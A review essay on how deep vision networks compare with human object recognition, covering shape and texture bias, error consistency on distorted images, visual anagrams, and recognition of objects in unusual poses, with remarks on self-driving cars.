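A network's shape bias can rise even as it becomes less sensitive to shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, gradually reduced the numerical precision of ResNet networks from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias rose. When the researchers measured sensitivity to shape and texture separately, both had fallen.

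### Human-like in 2016, blind to the whole in 2018

Two years before the cue-conflict study, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) had reached a much more favourable conclusion. Three networks and thirty people named coloured drawings of 61 common objects, along with grey versions and plain black silhouettes. The people saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The networks had learned only from photographs, but they correctly named 80 to 90 per cent of the coloured drawings. Their accuracy fell by about 15 per cent for the grey versions and a further 30 per cent for the silhouettes, but stayed well above chance. People also found the silhouettes considerably harder.

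The same researchers used nine invented shapes. Three were tall, three square and three wide, and each group had one spiky shape, one smooth shape and one made of cube-like pieces. People judge two spiky shapes to be alike even if one is tall and the other wide. The later layers of the networks grouped the shapes in the same way, although nobody had trained them to.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested VGG-19, one of the three networks in the 2016 study. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as an airplane with otter fur. The network's first choice matched the shape five times and the texture four times. Those nine images give a shape bias of 0.56, which leaves out the other 31. The network did better with manufactured objects than with animals. Its first choice was also wrong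 for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, which people recognise easily. Its first or second choice for 14 of the outlines was "envelope", probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

In their last experiment, Baker and colleagues changed the overall shape of objects while preserving the local features of their contours. Human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers changed the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks stopped giving correct answers.

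These results are compatible with those of 2016, because a network can name some silhouettes from a few distinctive stretches of edge. Spiky, smooth and cube-like shapes also differ in their local contours, so a network could group them as people do without representing the whole shape. Kubilius and colleagues showed that networks are sensitive to shape in ways that resemble human judgments, and Baker and colleagues showed that this sensitivity was largely to local contours. The finding by Baker and colleagues applies to the labels that two older networks produced. They acknowledge that a network can contain information about shape that other cues override when it chooses a label, although they designed their experiments to make that explanation less likely.

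### Doubts about texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the cue-conflict result most directly. It points out that the texture in the combined images often includes recognisable pieces of the object it came from. The texture also fills the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image gets more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape.

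The objection about the background seems right. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks when the texture outside the object was removed. The nearly even split in Baker and colleagues' first experiment, which confined the texture to the silhouette, also supports the objection.

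Kim and colleagues also found a problem with the human results. They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of images, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they could not identify the textures. For example, a volunteer who cannot tell that the grey pattern on a cat-shaped image came from an elephant has little choice but to answer "cat".

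Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs. To disrupt the arrangement, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a six-by-six grid also broke up local contours, and a smoothing filter reduced texture. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83 per cent of its original accuracy after the three-by-three shuffle and 80 per cent after the smoothing, but only 28 per cent after the six-by-six shuffle. People kept 76 per cent of theirs after the six-by-six shuffle. The same network with modern training kept 62 per cent after that shuffle, so better training closed much of the gap with people.

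These figures support the view that older networks depended heavily on local contours. They are weaker evidence against a reliance on texture because, by the researchers' own measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place. The 2018 and 2025 results do not strictly contradict each other, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise objects without it when shape gives the same answer.

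Kim and colleagues' replacement test has 6,000 images in 20 categories. It presents shape and texture separately and scores a network by how high the correct label ranks among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with a texture bias of 0.77 under cue conflict. But the researchers chose ten categories for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive textures, so the even balance may partly reflect that choice. Older networks probably relied less on texture than the 2018 figures suggested, but how much less depends on the test.

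### Learning to see as an infant does

Newborn babies have blurry vision, see little colour and miss faint contrasts, but networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They collected decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a schedule for degrading training images. Early in training, the network received blurred, almost colourless images without their fainter contrasts, and the images gradually improved as its simulated age increased. All the tests used sharp images.

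A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The version of the schedule that most favoured shape raised the bias to 0.90, slightly above the 0.88 the researchers give for children aged four to six. A milder version raised the bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent, so a network can follow shape more often without losing accuracy.

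The researchers then tried each part of the schedule alone. Blur, which earlier work had emphasised, raised the bias only to 0.41, while removing faint contrasts raised it to 0.73. Their explanation is that strong contrasts mostly mark the large structures in an image, while weak ones mostly carry texture. The effect was smaller when they presented the same degraded images in random order. Most of these comparisons used one trained network per condition, but the effect appeared with three collections of photographs and nine network designs. These results do not establish that infants come to rely on shape for the same reason. The researchers describe the schedule as an approximation, and it leaves out things like movement, touch and language.

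In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) removed texture in another way, using event cameras, which record changes in brightness and so pick up edges more reliably than surfaces. They trained an ordinary image network partly to reproduce the outputs of a network that had learned from event data. The trained network's shape bias moved towards the human range, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. Shuffling the tiles of an image lowered its performance more than a standard network's, which is some evidence that it had come to depend on larger structures.

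### Blurring without retraining

Blurring the input can have a similar effect on a network that is already trained. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, slightly blurred the test images given to a large vision transformer trained on images and text. Its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the human average on the same benchmark, and its mistakes became more like people's. Its accuracy on the benchmark's distorted images fell from 78 to 72 per cent, which is also the human figure.

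Blur removes fine texture, so a network given blurred images bases fewer of its answers on texture. People saw the images sharp but still responded like a network with blurred input. Wolff and colleagues suggest that this is because human vision also blurs images. The volunteers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and at such short exposures people are relatively insensitive to fine detail. The blur that best matched human behaviour was also close to the one that best matched measurements of this sensitivity. If that is right, part of the difference between people and networks in earlier experiments came from giving the networks detail that the people barely had time to see.

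The network's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to recognise many of the shapes. Shape bias is therefore a poor guide to whether a vision system is good enough for a car. Blurring the camera images might bring the system's score closer to a human's, but it would make distant signs harder to read.

### The same parts in a different order

Neither a high shape bias nor a smaller drop in accuracy after shuffling shows that a network uses the overall arrangement of an object's parts. People in Burgert and colleagues' experiment did better when images were shuffled in large tiles than in small ones, presumably because one large tile can contain a bear's entire face. A better test would keep every part and make the correct answer depend only on how the parts are arranged.

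Doshi and colleagues built such a test from visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square tiles that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. The researchers made the anagrams with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator calculated one correction towards the first animal in one arrangement and another towards the second animal in the other arrangement, then combined the two. The test has 72 pairs of images drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so random guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts.

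ResNet-50 scored 17 per cent. Networks that can only analyse small patches scored between 1 and 6 per cent, so the edges where tiles meet do not reveal the answer. The best networks scored about 78 per cent, which Doshi and colleagues describe as approaching human performance. The most informative comparison is between two transformers of the same size, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other on images paired with text. They were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76 and 75 per cent, but on the anagrams the first scored 24 per cent and the second 78. Although transformers can relate distant patches, they therefore do not always learn to do so.

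The researchers also tested whether the successful networks compare distant parts. They used DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also learned without labels and scored 61 per cent. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its near neighbours. Limiting the exchange to distant patches made little difference.

Training on repainted photographs had a large effect on shape bias but almost none on the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in that score. Much of the apparent progress towards human shape recognition was probably just a reduced reliance on texture.

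Lu and colleagues found something similar with shapes hidden in scenes, where the objects in a landscape or a street together form, say, the outline of an animal. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 9 per cent of images, the network trained on repainted photographs in 14 per cent, and the one trained on the infant schedule in 36 per cent. The infant schedule therefore seems to have improved more than the ratio. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two general-purpose vision-language models, identified the shape in 15 and 21 per cent of images, even when the researchers told them to look for one. Both models are now old, and their successors may do better.

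### How much of the gap remains

Networks can match people on the original shape-bias score, and the gap persists mainly in networks with ordinary training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, still found that standard networks mostly followed texture, and that training them with language made them rely more on shape.

The conflict images in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* come from a dataset of small pictures, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

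The gap in arrangement is harder to close, and it varies much more between networks. A network with a human-like shape bias can still fail most of the anagrams, and the best network scored only 36 per cent on hidden shapes, a task that people find easy. Some newer networks do use the larger structure of an image. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the recent transformers tested use shape to separate an object from its background, and that several do so equally well when textures are randomised. Baker and colleagues had doubted that convolutional networks could represent this distinction. Nobody has yet compared the transformers directly with people on this task.

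For a car, the arrangement of an object's parts matters most when the parts are ambiguous. A heap of clothes at the kerb and a person crouching there may share the same fabric and many of the same folds, and only the position of the head and limbs tells them apart. None of these experiments tested driving software, and most used pictures of a single object. Many cars also carry lidar, which is much less affected by surface patterns than a camera, so it should help with a bus wrapped in a picture of a forest. But lidar alone would not make a network use the arrangement of the whole object, because a network can also learn to classify lidar data from local fragments.

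## Whether machines make the mistakes people make

Researchers built the anagrams and hidden shapes to reveal differences between people and networks. A more general way to compare them is to show both the same pictures and see which ones each gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose a driver and a network each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly, but the driver misses the 20 darkest pictures and the network misses the 20 in which the object is upside down. They must be relying on different things, even though their accuracy is equal.

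Mistakes reveal more than correct answers about how people or machines recognize objects. An observer who recognizes a zebra by its stripes and one who recognizes it by its outline will both label a picture of a zebra correctly. Their answers will differ only when the stripes or the outline is misleading.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, to show that identical output does not prove an identical method. Both programs always return the same sorted list, but they sort it in different ways. Inferring that two methods differ is safer, because observers who share a method should tend to fail on the same pictures. If two observers' failures overlap no more than chance would predict, they probably use different methods.

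### Measuring shared errors

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures however they work. Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues adapted from the social sciences, therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\text{error consistency}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, expected agreement is $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

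An error consistency of 0 means that two observers' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. If both observers are right 80 per cent of the time, we would expect them to agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 per cent, of the pictures. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their error consistency is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Out of 100 pictures, each observer misses 20, and they miss 12 of the same ones, compared with four expected by chance.

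Error consistency cannot reach 1 when the observers differ in accuracy. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, they can agree on at most 75 per cent of the pictures, even if the person misses everything the network misses. The agreement expected by chance is 68 per cent, so their score can be at most 0.22. A low score may therefore mean only that one observer is much more accurate than the other.

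Error consistency also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a blurred bicycle for a chair and a network mistakes it for a knife, the measure counts this as agreement. A related measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the pictures that both observers got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong label, again correcting for chance.

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. It averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, although networks agreed closely with one another. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose developers had called it the best current model of the primate ventral stream. Its error consistency was 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50. A network can therefore predict brain recordings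 well and still make much the same mistakes as an ordinary image classifier.

The results were less stark for black silhouettes. There, networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also made more human-like errors.

### The distorted-image benchmark

Most of the later work uses a benchmark of 17 sets of altered images from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Five of the sets each use a single alteration, such as turning photographs into silhouettes or replacing them with sketches. The other twelve use distortions such as noise, rotation and reduced contrast, most of them at several strengths.

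The human data consist of 85,120 answers from 90 people. For each answer, a person in a darkened room saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, then chose one of sixteen categories, such as dog, chair or car. Everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures, so researchers can compare errors picture by picture.

The researchers ran 52 networks on the same images. The best ones matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the image sets, but a large gap in error consistency remained. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five sets, which included sketches and blurred photographs, but not on the other twelve.

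Networks with quite different designs again made similar errors. The researchers suggest this is because the networks were trained on similar data and so learned the same shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label in the training images but not elsewhere. As this explanation predicts, they found evidence that two networks of the same design agree less when trained on different images than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. Some of the difference between networks and people may therefore come from the networks' training data rather than their design.

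The benchmark has few participants, usually four for each strength of a distortion. The researchers defend this as normal practice in vision science, where a few people complete many trials under tightly controlled conditions. That makes each person's results more reliable, but four people give only six pairs for estimating how much people agree.

The short exposure is a larger limitation. It suits a comparison with networks that have no feedback, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. A driver can usually look again. The sixteen categories include bicycle, car and truck but not person, and each picture is a still image of one main object. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of recognizing an object at first glance, but a poor test of perceiving a road scene.

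### Errors as pictures get harder

The strengths of different distortions are not comparable. A blur setting of 10 and a noise setting of 0.35 are inputs to two different image-processing formulas, so a network that seems human-like under blur but not under noise may simply have had an easier test with blur. Averaging over all the strengths is also a problem because it includes pictures that nobody can recognise.

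Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy as a common scale. They took 14 of the benchmark's 17 image sets, which gave them 65 conditions, each a distortion at one strength. They scored each condition by how far it lowered human performance:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{l}_{d}-\bar{l}_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

Here $l$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy of $a$. The score is the average of $l$ on distorted pictures, $\bar{l}_d$, minus its average on undistorted ones, $\bar{l}_u$, all divided by $s_u$, the spread of $l$ between people on undistorted pictures. The undistorted average was about 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of just under 90 per cent, with a spread of 0.28. A distortion of any kind that brought everyone down to 75 per cent would score about −3.7.

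Xu and colleagues then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores. Four curves fitted best, and the researchers treat these as four regimes of difficulty. In the hardest regime, people did no better than guessing. The researchers leave it out of the comparison with networks because errors on unrecognisable pictures are mostly noise.

Under moderate distortion, people tended to misidentify the same pictures and often gave the same wrong label, as if something in the picture led them to it. Under severe distortion, errors depended more on the individual. The researchers measured agreement as the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement. They divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people in the same condition, because a network can hardly be expected to match people better than people match one another.

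They tested 31 networks, of which 13 were convolutional, nine were vision-language models and nine were in a group labelled vision transformers.

| Regime | Human accuracy | Networks with the most human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to that on undistorted pictures | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately lower | Vision-language and convolutional, ahead of transformers |
| Far | Much lower, but mostly above chance | Vision-language and transformers, ahead of convolutional |
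| Extreme | At chance | Left out |

Convolutional networks did well under moderate distortion even though they rely on texture more than people do. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually indicate the same answer while both are visible, so an observer who relies on texture can fail on much the same pictures as one who relies on shape. Severe distortion destroys fine texture, and under severe blur and noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Transformers, by contrast, made the least human-like errors of all under moderate distortion, although they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures.

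This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the three groups differ in more than design. The vision-language models had trained on far more images than most of the others, so their lead does not show that language caused it. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The change in ranking between regimes is more informative than any single rank, because it shows that an average over all distortions can hide opposite results.

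In both regimes, the pictures one person misidentified were a better guide to which ones another person would misidentify than any network's answers were. But under moderate distortion, several networks came close to agreeing with people on the wrong label as often as people agreed with each other, so some pictures mislead people and networks in the same way.

### Confusions that run one way

An observer may often mistake bicycles for chairs but hardly ever mistake chairs for bicycles. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured how lopsided such confusions are in people and networks. They used an earlier collection of human answers with the same sixteen categories and twelve kinds of distortion. For each of the 120 possible pairs of categories, they compared how often an observer mistook each category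 for the other.

People mistook one kind of object for another more often than the reverse in 71 per cent of pairs, but the average difference in those pairs was only about 4 percentage points. Networks did so in 54 per cent of pairs, with an average difference of 14 points. The networks tended to give the same few labels to many kinds of distorted object, while people spread their mistakes more evenly.

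The pattern of an observer's errors affects how informative a wrong answer is. An observer who says "truck" only for trucks and cars helps narrow down what the object is even when wrong, while one who says "truck" for almost anything noisy conveys very little. Caglar and colleagues simulated both patterns at equal accuracy and found opposite effects on the trade-off between information and error.

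Training on distorted images brought the networks' overall lopsidedness score closer to the human score, but the pattern behind it differed from the human one. The average difference in the networks' lopsided pairs fell to 3 points or less, below the human figure, while the share of pairs that were lopsided stayed between 50 and 58 per cent.

The human figure of 71 per cent may be partly an artefact, because Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as lopsided if the two rates differed at all, and one careless click could cause that. This problem has less effect on the finding that networks have stronger one-way confusions. On the overall measure, 15 newer networks, including transformers, were also all more lopsided than people.

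### Training on labels and on images

Most of these networks learned to predict a label from an image, which is called discriminative training. Generative training instead teaches a network which images are likely, so the network has to capture how objects normally look as a whole. Some researchers have argued that generative training produces more human-like vision. They cite Imagen, a Google image generator that can also classify pictures. Its error consistency with people is 0.31, higher than that of earlier networks.

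The comparison is not a clean one, because Imagen also differs from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept these factors fixed. They relied on a type of network that assigns a probability to an image $x$ and a label $y$ together, which splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

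The first term rewards giving an image the right label, and the second rewards modeling the images themselves well. The researchers trained eleven versions, shifting some weight from the first term to the second with each version.

Networks trained on a mixture of the discriminative term and the second term had higher error consistency with people than networks trained on either term alone. The comparison with the second term alone means little, because a network trained that way never learns to categorise. The improvement over purely discriminative training is more meaningful, although the mixed networks still scored below Imagen and other large generators.

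Chang Ortega and colleagues also compared the networks with people in ways that do not depend on errors. In one test, volunteers had clicked on the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The parts that most influenced a network's answer matched these clicks best when generative training had a weight of about 0.3. In another test, the spread of a network's scores over the possible labels best matched the spread of people's answers at a weight of 0.8. The difference between these weights suggests that human-like vision is not a single property.

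Generative training does not seem necessary for human-like errors, though. Imagen shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the images the same way for an ordinary vision-language model, its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's.

### From unlike errors to unlike perception

Results like these tempt people to conclude that machines do not perceive objects as we do. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

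1. Observers who recognise objects by the same process tend to fail on the same pictures.
2. People and networks share far fewer failures than people share with one another.
3. So people and networks recognise objects by different processes.
4. To recognise an object by a different process is to perceive it differently.
5. So people and networks perceive objects differently.

The claim that a shared process leads to shared failures holds only if the observers work under similar conditions. Two people with identical brains would fail on different pictures if one of them had forgotten her glasses. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction linguists make between competence and performance to this problem. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion, which also depends on things like eyesight, time pressure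 and the way it has to respond. A fluent speaker who makes grammatical slips when tired still knows the language. Firestone argued that many differences between people and machines may be differences in performance, and that a fair test should place similar limits on both.

The benchmark does not fully meet this standard. People had a fifth of a second to view each image and were limited by human eyesight, while the networks received every pixel. The blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues corrects part of this mismatch in visual detail. Blurring raised their best network's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. This closed more than half of the gap, which strongly supports Firestone's point. The result also limits what can be concluded from Xu and colleagues' finding that no network matches the agreement between people, because they did not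 adjust the images for human eyesight.

Some of the gap remained, however. Even the best filter the researchers found, which they fitted to the benchmark's own pictures, raised the score only to 0.38. The remaining difference could reflect competence or some other mismatch in the test. Eyesight is also unlikely to explain the results on visual anagrams, where networks that were equally accurate on photographs scored very differently. Those networks seem more likely to have differed in what they had learned.

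The choice of pictures can also bias a comparison. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs in small steps until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, compared with only 0.14 for computer vision systems. They concluded that human vision uses features that the systems lacked. But they had designed the last step to be the point where people began to fail. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later experiment in which a machine chose the crops, and a network had a fairly large drop while people had a small one.

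The same concern applies to Xu and colleagues' scale, which sorts pictures by how hard they are for people. A scale based on what is hard for networks might produce a different ranking. Using human difficulty still makes sense for testing whether networks fail where people do, but it cannot show how people behave near the limits of a network's ability.

Accuracy also complicates the premise about shared failures. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency that a network of any given accuracy could have with the people in the benchmark. This maximum peaks at 0.67 for a network about as accurate as those people, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A machine that recognised almost everything would necessarily differ from people in its errors, because it would make so few. Some of the difference between machine and human errors therefore reflects better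 recognition.

These objections weaken, but do not refute, the case that machines and people use different processes to recognize objects. Differences in eyesight, exposure time and accuracy can explain much of the difference in errors, but they do not readily explain why networks agree so much more with one another than with people.

It is harder to judge whether a different process means that machines do not perceive objects, because "perceive" can mean several things. If it means recognising an object by the process people use, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But it does not follow if perceiving an object means having an experience of it. A colour-blind driver consistently confuses things that other drivers can tell apart but still sees the traffic lights, so making different errors is compatible with having experiences.

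### The dispute over networks as models of human vision

These comparisons also matter to vision scientists because many of them use networks as models of the brain. VanRullen (2017), in *Perception Science in the Age of Deep Neural Networks*, expressed the early optimism about this approach. He accepted that networks differed from brains in important ways, such as needing huge numbers of labelled examples and mostly lacking feedback, but he expected engineers to remove these differences. He also pointed out that researchers can inspect every unit of a network, which they cannot do with a brain. He acknowledged, however, that reproducing a behaviour is not the same as understanding it.

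In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a high score on a benchmark of brain recordings or human answers is only a correlation. A network could score well using features that people do not use, as long as those features are correlated with the ones they do. In an earlier experiment, Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Bowers had added to each training picture a single pixel whose position or colour gave away the category. The network learned to rely on the pixel, which a person would probably not notice. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to run controlled experiments instead, changing one factor at a time and checking whether networks respond as people do. They claimed that networks fail to reproduce most of the findings psychologists have obtained this way.

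Error consistency may not be a safe measure of how alike networks and people are. A rising score could mean that a network's features increasingly coincide with human ones on the benchmark's pictures without being the same features. The findings on convolutional networks fit this worry, since their errors resembled people's under moderate distortion but diverged once the texture was gone. But error consistency is much better at exposing differences than at confirming similarities, so this problem casts less doubt on the finding that a gap exists than on claims of likeness.

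The journal published Bowers and colleagues' article with more than twenty replies. James DiCarlo and colleagues objected that most rival theories in psychology cannot predict from a photograph what a person will see. Researchers can at least test and improve a flawed model that makes predictions about any image, and shared benchmarks show whether it is improving. This is a fair defence of networks as a research tool, but it does not answer the complaint that benchmarks may reward the wrong features. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, so the failure of some networks does not rule out the rest. Bowers and colleagues could reasonably reply that an approach flexible enough to survive any failure explains very little until someone commits to a particular network.

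*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) emphasizes what networks learn from and how they learn. The distorted-image benchmark partly supports this, because the networks trained on the most images often made the most human-like errors. But more data helped mainly on the five image sets where people had been more accurate than the networks. On the other twelve, networks became more accurate than people without making human-like errors, so more data alone is unlikely to be enough.

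Much of this dispute is about how to do research. Scientists who call the problems fixable acknowledge that today's networks have them, and a scientist can believe that networks will eventually explain human vision while accepting that today's do not.

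## Objects and scenes unlike the training examples

The distorted pictures used to compare errors mostly showed familiar objects from familiar angles. On the road, a car may also meet things that its training set lacks or shows only in another form, such as a lorry on its side, a sofa in the middle lane or a flooded street. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ markedly from the examples the system learned from.

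### Novelty for a network and for a person

One way to measure how new an image is to a network is to find the training example closest to it:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\min_j \lVert h(x)-h(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes from image $x$, the $x_j$ are the training images, and the bars stand for the distance between two lists. This measure can fail because it depends on what information $h$ keeps. A network that learned only to separate cars from pedestrians may discard the information that distinguishes a sofa from a car. If it does, the sofa's list will be close to those of the cars, and the sofa will count as familiar.

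Another approach is to train a network to estimate how probable an image is, and to treat improbable images as new. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. They trained networks only on small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the networks gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

How unfamiliar something seems to a person also depends on what they can work out about it. A driver who has never seen a bus on its side knows that buses are solid and can tip over, so the sight is surprising but still makes sense. Conversely, a horse-drawn carriage may be rare for most drivers but appear many times in Waymo's recordings, because the company's cars have driven 200 million miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year, roughly the national average, would need almost 15,000 years to drive that far.

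### Familiar objects in odd poses

In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of 30 objects and gave images of them to Inception-v3, a Google network that recognised the objects in their usual positions. The network mislabelled the objects in about 97 per cent of poses. It also labelled a real photograph of an overturned school bus as a snowplough. But the researchers did not test people, and some objects are hard for anyone to recognise from below or end-on.

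Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and networks on the same images. They rendered three-dimensional models of 51 objects in 180 random rotations each, and used a network called EfficientNet to choose among the images. The final set had 51 upright images, 51 rotated images that EfficientNet labelled correctly and 45 rotated images that it labelled wrongly. For each image, the person or network chose between the right label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

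Twenty-four people took part. In the first test, half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, and half a second of flickering noise followed every image. Everyone then repeated the test with no time limit.

| Viewer | Upright, % correct | Rotated, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
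| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people were unaffected by rotation, but the image networks lost about a third of their accuracy. The same networks scored between 91 and 100 per cent when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the computer-generated look of the pictures did not cause the drop.

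The averages probably overstate the networks' difficulty with a typical odd pose, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had got wrong, and it gets only about 14.5 per cent of random poses wrong. The five networks averaged 80.0 per cent on the images EfficientNet got right and 54.2 per cent on those it got wrong. Weighting these two scores by how often each kind of pose occurs gives about 76 per cent, which is higher than the unweighted average of 67 per cent but still far below the human score.

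People who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the networks, but people and networks failed on different images. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, presumably because its legs look like matches, while most people recognized it from its overall structure. People had trouble with a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade, which the networks identified correctly, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues picked these examples by eye, but their measurements of error consistency also showed that the networks agreed more with one another than with people.

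People recognise hard images better when they have more time, which suggests that they do extra processing, perhaps by gathering more evidence, using feedback within the visual system, or moving their eyes from part to part. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites older experiments in which the time people needed to name an object rose steadily with its angle from upright. An ordinary image network takes the same time over every picture. Without a time limit, people took two seconds on average, including the time to choose a label and press a key. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, so a driver may have to brake before recognising an overturned vehicle.

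Gemini 1.5 Flash and its larger version, which scored 96.6 per cent, show that machines can recognise objects in odd poses. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models might compare both labels with the image before answering, as people can, or that Gemini's training data was different. The other models also received both labels and did worse, which makes the training data a somewhat more likely explanation. All these models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, but Gemini scored so high that the test can measure little further improvement.

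A car may not benefit from that progress directly, since large vision-language models are too slow to control emergency braking. Adding unusual poses to the training data of a smaller network is also difficult, because a line of code can blur or recolour an existing photograph but can't turn over the object in it. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* notes that the most robust network of its time had trained on 300 million images.

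In June 2020 a Tesla in Taiwan drove into the roof of a lorry that was lying on its side across a motorway. The driver told police that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The system may have failed to detect the lorry because of its unusual position, but the cause could equally have been that the roof was a large, pale, stationary surface.

### Darkness and bad weather

People struggle to see in bad light too. In a 2005 study by Joanne Wood, Richard Tyrrell and Trent Carberry, ten younger and ten older people drove around a closed circuit at night and responded when they first recognised a pedestrian. With dipped headlights and glare, they recognised only 5 per cent of pedestrians dressed in black. When there was no glare and the pedestrians wore reflective strips that showed how their limbs moved, the drivers recognised all of them.

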